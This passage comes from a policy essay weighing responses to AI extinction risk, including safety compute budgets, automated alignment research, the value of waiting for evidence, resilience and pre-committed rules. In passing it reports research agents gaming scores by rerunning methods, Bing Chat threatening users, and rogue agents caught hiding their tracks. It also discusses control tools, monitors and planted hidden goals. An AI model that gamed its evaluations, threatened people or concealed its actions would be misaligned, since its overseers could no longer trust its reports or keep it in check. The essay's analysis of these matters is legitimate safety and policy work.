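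If the computing power for safety comes from what customers would have used, devoting a constant share of about 15% to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using the same budget early lowers it to 51%. In that case, the developer starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and returns to 5% by the halfway point. Early work reduces the risk more because what researchers learn protects against all later danger, and customers lose less while the stock of chips is small. The same early approach lowers a starting risk of 25% to 14%, and one of 10% to 5.3%.

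As Gan says, these are scenario results, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety work so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that risk to 40%, and he kept the same proportions for lower risks, so extra safety work removes a little under half of the accumulated danger in all three cases. The 5.3% therefore depends on researchers learning this fast. In a variant where safety work is a quarter as productive, the starting risk is 98%, and nearly tripling the safety share lowers it only to 97%.

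His answer about who should give up computing power for safety depends on what happens to the chips used for capability research once the most capable system exists and research no longer needs them. If customers can use the chips at once, they benefit from finishing early, and slowing research hurts them more than losing some service now. Only customers should then give up computing power. If the chips would sit idle, delay does little harm and research should give up some as well. The dividing line is a customer share of 63.5% of computing power after completion.

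The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If research initially uses more than about 64% of computing power, losing one percentage point causes so little delay that research should give up as much computing power as customers can use. Anthropic's figure is 73%, so Gan concludes that the company should trim capability research before rationing customers further. But he adds that this figure includes free users and internal use, so research's actual share could be below 64%.

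The source of the computing power for safety research also affects how many premises the case for the policy needs. If the developer takes it from serving customers, it loses revenue but can still release every new capability on the original date and keep its place in the race. If the developer takes it from capability research, it slows down, and its rivals' behaviour matters again, much as it does in a pause. Money from a government or a foundation avoids this choice, provided the researchers can get chips and access to good enough models.

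### Evidence that the work succeeds

The best news for safety investment in 2026 was that AI agents reduced alignment failures that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the model's scores on several public tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the best method also improved behaviour on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

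Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five of them working for two days cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods, and the agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But it still suggests that a shortage of researchers needn't limit how much money can usefully be spent on this kind of work.

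In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

Better scores may do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. An agent can't improve a score on a failure that nobody has found yet, and the failures that matter most may appear only in more capable models. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and warn that more determined cheating might be harder to catch. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which summarises the work,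 calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. On that view, fixing today's failures faster removes only a small part of the danger.

If no test exists, somebody has to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, for 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. The error bars are about ten points either way, so 60% is hard to distinguish from chance. The same model scored 69% on pairs that addressed different questions, so the weakness may not last.

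The human results matter just as much to a funder. Baig and colleagues estimated that agreement among the researchers was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Discussing them and leaving out less confident judgments raised it to 68%. A funder who hands out a much larger safety budget will therefore waste a good part of it, and won't know which part for some time.

Results on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations are mixed. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May, was more encouraging. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training it on cases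 like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. Training can apparently produce good behaviour that carries over, but a developer who trains only on cases like those in a test may raise the score without much improving behaviour elsewhere.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside AI models, used to aim for a full understanding of how they work. It now concentrates on research that could help within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning. Lindsey explains that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who only read the text may miss more. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Both changes seem sensible if dangerous systems are near.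 But extra money may then go towards watching present models more closely, and the deeper understanding that might make a superintelligence safe could remain short of funds.

This evidence is enough to justify a modest increase in spending. The break-even figure of 0.00003 percentage points per billion dollars is so low that the money is worth risking even if it will probably achieve nothing. But Jones arrives at large shares of GDP only by assuming that money can remove half of the risk. None of these results supports that assumption, so it is still a guess.

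### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Some critics of safety investment fear that more of it would mostly speed up the race to build more capable AI, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide its training. Companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots.

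Whether a safety programme that also hastens superintelligence does more harm than good depends on how much preparation time people lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programme would lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points if it had no effect on the timetable, and that each lost month of preparation raises the risk by 0.2 points. If the programme brings superintelligence forward by three months, it still lowers the risk by 0.9 points. It does net harm only if it brings superintelligence forward by more than seven and a half months, which would be a lot for work that uses a small part of the industry's computing power.

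In one variant of Gan's model, safety work advances capabilities a fifth as much as the same amount of capability research does. Nearly tripling the safety share then lowers the risk from 75% to 58.7%, compared with 58.1% without this spillover, so a moderate spillover hardly matters in his scenario. His model leaves out the possibility that a single discovery from safety research makes all capability research faster, which would matter much more.

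The same concern applies to AI agents that do research. The loop that Chen and colleagues used to make models more honest would work just as well for making them better at programming, and feedback on programming is easier to get. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. A funder can reduce the problem by favouring work with little commercial use, such as methods for detecting deception by models, over work that mainly makes models more helpful.

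### Still exposed

The obvious objection is that people who call a ten percent risk unacceptable shouldn't settle for five. Even on Gan's assumptions, a 10% risk falls only to 5.3%, and the most favourable row of the table above leaves 5.7%. Both are far above any limit a safety regulator would allow. A factory owner who learns that his boiler has a one in ten chance of exploding doesn't meet his obligations by hiring a better engineer while the boiler runs. The companies' safety budgets do even less to answer people who object that AI companies impose the risk without consent, since nobody has agreed to the smaller risk either.

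Supporters of investment can reply that it may be the most anyone can get soon. Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, and the United States and China have agreed on nothing that would slow either of them. A foundation can pay for research this month. If a worldwide pause would remove four percentage points of risk but a campaign would raise its chances by only five percentage points, the campaign is worth 0.2 points, and a research programme that removes 0.5 is the better use of the same effort. (These numbers are invented too.)

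That is a good reason to start with investment, but not to stop there. The reasoning would also fail if safety spending made stronger measures less likely, for example because companies cited their safety budgets to argue against a proposed law. With the same numbers, a programme that removes 0.5 percentage points of risk does net harm if it lowers the chance of the pause by more than 12.5 percentage points. An effect that large seems unlikely, and safety research can also make stronger measures more likely. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment tests, which needed funding to develop.

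A harder problem is that money can't always replace time. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. They expect that some of the harder failures will appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe a failure reliably. A larger budget pays for more runs at once, but a researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next still has to wait for it. Relying on investment alone therefore means betting that enough of these experiments can be finished before superintelligence arrives.

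## When the judgment supports only more research

A person can find a ten percent risk unacceptable and still oppose every restriction on AI for now, because she doesn't know which restriction would help. She may then prefer a policy that only funds research on the risk.

A story from the engineer Bryan Cantrill supports such caution. As a first-year student, he and some friends walked into a computer lab full of people writing term papers and announced, as a prank, that a virus was spreading through the machines. The students panicked, and some lost their work when they switched off their computers. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, tells the story as a warning to technologists who frighten the public about AI, but it is also an example of precautions causing all the damage, because there was no virus.

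The strongest argument for learning first is how much is unknown. The ten percent estimate could be far too high or too low, and nobody can be sure how a pause or a licensing law would change the risk. Mistakes may also be hard to undo, because investors who leave during a pause might not return, and a regulator with broad new powers might not give them up. A year of study does little harm by comparison, and it could show that a restriction is unnecessary or that a different one would work better.

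### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the person making it learns something first. In an invented example, the risk is equally likely to be 19% or 1%, so it averages 10%. A government can adopt a measure that halves the risk but has drawbacks as bad as adding five percentage points of risk.

If the government acts now, it removes five points of risk on average but gives up the equivalent of five, so it breaks even. If it first learns which risk is the true one, it acts only when the risk is 19%. It then gains 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 points half the time and nothing the other half, so learning the answer immediately is worth 2.25 points on average. If each year of waiting adds one point of risk, that gain is gone after 2.25 years.

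The value of the answer depends on how close the decision is.

| Cost of the measure | Gain from the best choice now | Gain from learning first | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 4.9 points | 4.9 points | 0 |
| 2 points | 3 points | 3.75 points | 0.75 points |
| 5 points | 0 | 2.25 points | 2.25 points |
| 8 points | 0 (don't act) | 0.75 points | 0.75 points |
| 10 points | 0 (don't act) | 0 | 0 |

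The measure in the top row is cheap enough to adopt even if the risk is only 1%, while the one in the bottom row costs too much even if the risk is 19%. In both cases, learning which figure is right wouldn't change what the government does, so it has no reason to wait for more research. The need for research is therefore a poor reason to put off cheap measures, such as a modest safety budget, and a much better reason to put off expensive ones whose merits are in doubt.

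Real studies are also sometimes wrong. If this one is right only three times in four, its value falls to about 1.1 points, and a delay of a little over 13 months cancels that out.

The same arithmetic applies if people are sure of the 10% but unsure of the remedy. If the measure is equally likely to remove 9.5 points or 0.5, learning which is again worth 2.25 points. Research on remedies is probably more useful to someone who has already judged the risk unacceptable, because she has made up her mind about its size. The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* treats the near-term survival of the species as depending on the answer to its title question. An answer would help people estimate the risk and decide whether money, time or a permanent stop would do most to reduce it.

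### Acting while learning

In the example so far, the government can either act or study the risk. It could also adopt the measure immediately, study the risk while the measure is in force, and lift it if the risk turns out to be low.

Suppose the measure's five points of cost are spread evenly over five years, the measure prevents the extra risk that waiting would add, and the study takes one year. Acting first gains 4.5 points if the risk is high and loses one if it is low, for an average gain of 1.75. Studying first gains 2.25 points but loses one to the delay, leaving 1.25. Acting first is therefore better here, unless the chance that the government will lift the measure after the study finds a low risk is below about 71%, in which case studying first is better.

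So the case for research without restrictions must assume that a restriction would be harder to undo than another year of unrestricted development. Both are hard to undo in some ways. Nobody can recall a model published during that year, and an industry that has grown richer will be better able to fight a law.

Whether it makes sense to wait for more research also depends on what someone means by "unacceptable". On the comparative reading, research can show which option is best, so waiting for it may be sensible. Waiting is much harder to justify if "unacceptable" means above a tolerability limit. Even the low figure in the example, 1% over a decade, is about 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the Health and Safety Executive's limit for the public. Both possible answers are over the limit, so learning which is correct won't make the activity tolerable. Someone who objects that companies impose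 the risk without consent will add that the companies continue to impose it during the study.

### Doubts about the number

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Evan Hubinger's post estimating a risk of more than 10% for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. Jake Gold accepts that technical people can usefully put probabilities on uncertain beliefs, to compare and update them, but he objects that these numbers come from no data or model. Epidemiologists in the Covid-19 pandemic had earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, while forecasters of AI extinction have neither. Gold wants people to keep warning about AI, but to explain how things could go wrong instead of giving a number.

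Cantrill puts the burden of proof on those who raise the alarm, citing Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He also thinks that frightened experts catch the fear from one another, so that their number starts to pass for evidence. That is a fair warning about surveys, since a hundred people who read the same books don't supply a hundred independent estimates. His argument from his own field is that engineering takes more than intelligence. It requires action in the physical world, which robots can't yet manage and which people can refuse to delegate. (Those who worry about AI usually reply that a clever enough system could pay or deceive people into doing the physical work.)

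The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, they called estimating the probability of such a risk "not meaningful" because no past data exist to calibrate it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they wrote that they were describing the median outcome they expected and hadn't tried to attach probabilities. That outcome is compatible with the ten percent estimate, since someone who gives catastrophe one chance in ten also expects, as her median outcome, that it won't happen.

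These objections mainly target premise 1, that the chance is about 10%, and much less the step from the judgment to a policy. If the critics are right, the estimate is too unreliable to show that a pause would do more good than harm, but its unreliability doesn't show that the risk is small. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) finds it hard to tell whether people who confidently dismiss AI risk are sure that it is negligible or think we should ignore a risk that isn't. He considers both positions unreasonable and argues that uncertainty with stakes this high calls for caution as well as research.

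Someone who replaces the single figure with a wide range can still draw some conclusions about policy. Suppose each policy in the earlier invented comparison costs the same as before and removes the same share of the risk, however large the risk is. A pause that holds is then worth adopting above a risk of 5%, licensing above 2.5% and safety investment above about 0.7%. A person who can say only that the risk is between 1% and 30% should support safety investment, because it is worth adopting anywhere in that range. Her uncertainty matters for licensing and most of all for the pause, so she should want research to inform those two decisions.

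### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer a policy of resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They also treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

Kapoor and Narayanan set out the case most fully in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026 as a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect, and that this justifies extraordinary measures such as keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such measures are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. Nuclear non-proliferation has been enormously costly, but it could rely on controlling enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent chokepoint, and they estimate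 that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

They would spend those months on defences. When worms first spread across the internet and teenagers brought down large shopping sites, companies paid people to report flaws, built better browsers and operating systems, and installed fixes sooner. Nobody restricted access to computers. For biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These defences work no matter who built the attacker's AI, so they don't depend on Chinese cooperation, and many would be worth having even if the risk of extinction were zero.

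Resilience suits misuse better than it suits the catastrophe behind the ten percent judgment, because it relies on people recovering from an attack and learning from it, as they do after a computer worm. Extinction would leave nobody to recover, so defences would have to stop a superintelligence's attack before it succeeded. They might do so if the attack needed a laboratory or a power grid that people had secured, but any estimate of how likely that is would be as speculative as the ten percent. Kapoor and Narayanan also object to restrictions that burden a company for harm that criminals do with its product. That objection loses its force when a company's own agents break out, because the company is then the responsible party.

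Kapoor and Narayanan seem to accept this last point. On 14 September, six days after Hubinger's post, they called for companies to be liable for what their agents do, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). As The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) notes, they didn't respond to the 10% figure directly. They rejected the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic and asked for investment in countering specific risks, above all cyberattacks. They put more faith in control than in extra work on alignment. Control means tools, such as sandboxes and monitoring, that limit what an agent can do even if its goals are bad. They even described organisational standards for companies as a key way to pace frontier AI development.

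In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. But they think the incidents support their view that trouble shows up early, since the agents were caught while they were bad at hiding their tracks and still far from doing serious harm. If trouble keeps showing up early, waiting is much safer, because people will survive the incidents that warn them. The evidence so far comes only from agents that were bad at hiding what they did, so it can't show what would happen with agents that are good at it.

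Resilience also requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and power companies to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government isn't known for such cooperation. They warn that policymakers who don't invest in resilience may have to fall back on the extraordinary measures anyway.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Academics have been debating a more general version of this argument under the name "evidence-based AI policy". Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, argued for such a policy in the journal *Science* in 2025. In a 2024 article with the same aim, Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that a "highly committal policy" should rest on risks that meet a high standard of evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that too high a standard blocks the rules that would produce the evidence.

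They also argue that the existing evidence is skewed. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Unprecedented dangers leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes made it easier to neglect the engineers' warnings. Industries have also asked for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take "no action" on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

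The tobacco comparison is a little unfair to sceptics about AI. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reported that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that existed. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it didn't disclose. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

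The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because policies differ greatly in how "committal" they are. A duty to report accidents commits a country to very little compared with a ten-year pause. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted incident reporting and monitoring, but didn't say what regulators should do about them. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules that would bring evidence to light, and found that all seven jurisdictions they examined, including the United States, China and the European Union, could pursue more of them.

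For anyone who favours only research, Casper's side has the stronger argument. Researchers can't learn much if companies choose what to show them. METR's harsher view of Anthropic's monitoring, for instance, depended on access to examples that the company hadn't published. A law requiring such access would make research much more likely to find something, and it is compatible with a research-only policy because developers could still build whatever they like.

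### Answers that come too late

Even with the best access, researchers may not be able to settle the important disputes in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had more than a hundred expert contributors. According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, the report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on too little evidence and waiting while the technology advances.

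Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute before he joined Resolution, thinks the only reasonable answer to the dilemma is to pause now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50% and says that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, since it reflects how many of the most basic debates about AI safety are unresolved. He expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. When 80,000 Hours asked him when the right time to slow down would be, he said a careful analysis would probably put it some way in the past.

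He expects late answers because of how feedback will change. While models are less capable than people, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct it. Once models are more capable, they will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. The evidence that would settle whether alignment methods still work after that change comes from systems that have already gone through it, and by then a bad answer may be useless.

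If Irving is right, the value of waiting in the invented example falls from 2.25 points to zero, and the government has to decide based on the average risk estimate. But at an average of 10%, the measure only broke even, so Irving's argument removes a reason for delay without supplying a reason to restrict AI. That reason has to come from the size of the risk and the effect of the measure. At his own estimate of 50%, a measure that halved the risk would gain 25 points and lose five, so the choice would be easy. A critic could reply that unresolved debates don't by themselves justify an estimate of 50%, since someone else could find the same debates just as unresolved and start from 5%.

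He may also be too pessimistic about smaller questions. Researchers can find out within months whether a monitor catches agents that misbehave on purpose, or whether a training method that works on one model also works on the next. The answers wouldn't settle whether superintelligence would be safe, but they could change a decision about a waiting period or the terms of a licence.

### Tying research to action

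More research is an adequate response to an unacceptable risk only if somebody will act on the results. A government that pays for a study without planning what to do about any of the possible findings has so far done nothing to reduce the risk. It may also respond to every result by commissioning another study, since a low estimate will seem reassuring and a high one will seem controversial.

The remedy is to state in advance which findings would lead to which restrictions. One of the milestones that Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024, a blueprint matching policies to different conditions in society, comes close to this. Casper and colleagues found the milestones too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met. A usable version would have to be more definite, like this hypothetical list.

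| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| Testers plant hidden goals in ten models, and the best detection methods miss three or more | Companies need a licence before using new models internally |
| AI systems complete a full cycle of AI research without human help | A cap on computing power for capability research |
| Detection methods find every planted goal in three successive generations of models | The government relaxes any restriction already in force |
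| No clear result after two years | The cap takes effect until there is one |

This plan has researchers look for the answer by a fixed date, unlike a plan to pause only if a danger sign appears. Each study needs a real chance of coming out either way, because a test that can't detect a high risk will reassure people even when the risk is high. Someone trusted also has to interpret the results. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes machine learning's leading conference for this role, though many attendees work for the companies concerned.

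The deadline should depend on how much is lost by waiting. In the example, waiting two years for a study would cancel nearly all of its benefit, and a less reliable study would justify about half as long a wait. The default if the deadline passes without a clear result matters even more, because companies hold much of the data. If development continues, a company that fears the answer can avoid restrictions by cooperating slowly, whereas a cap that takes effect at the deadline gives it a reason to help the researchers finish.
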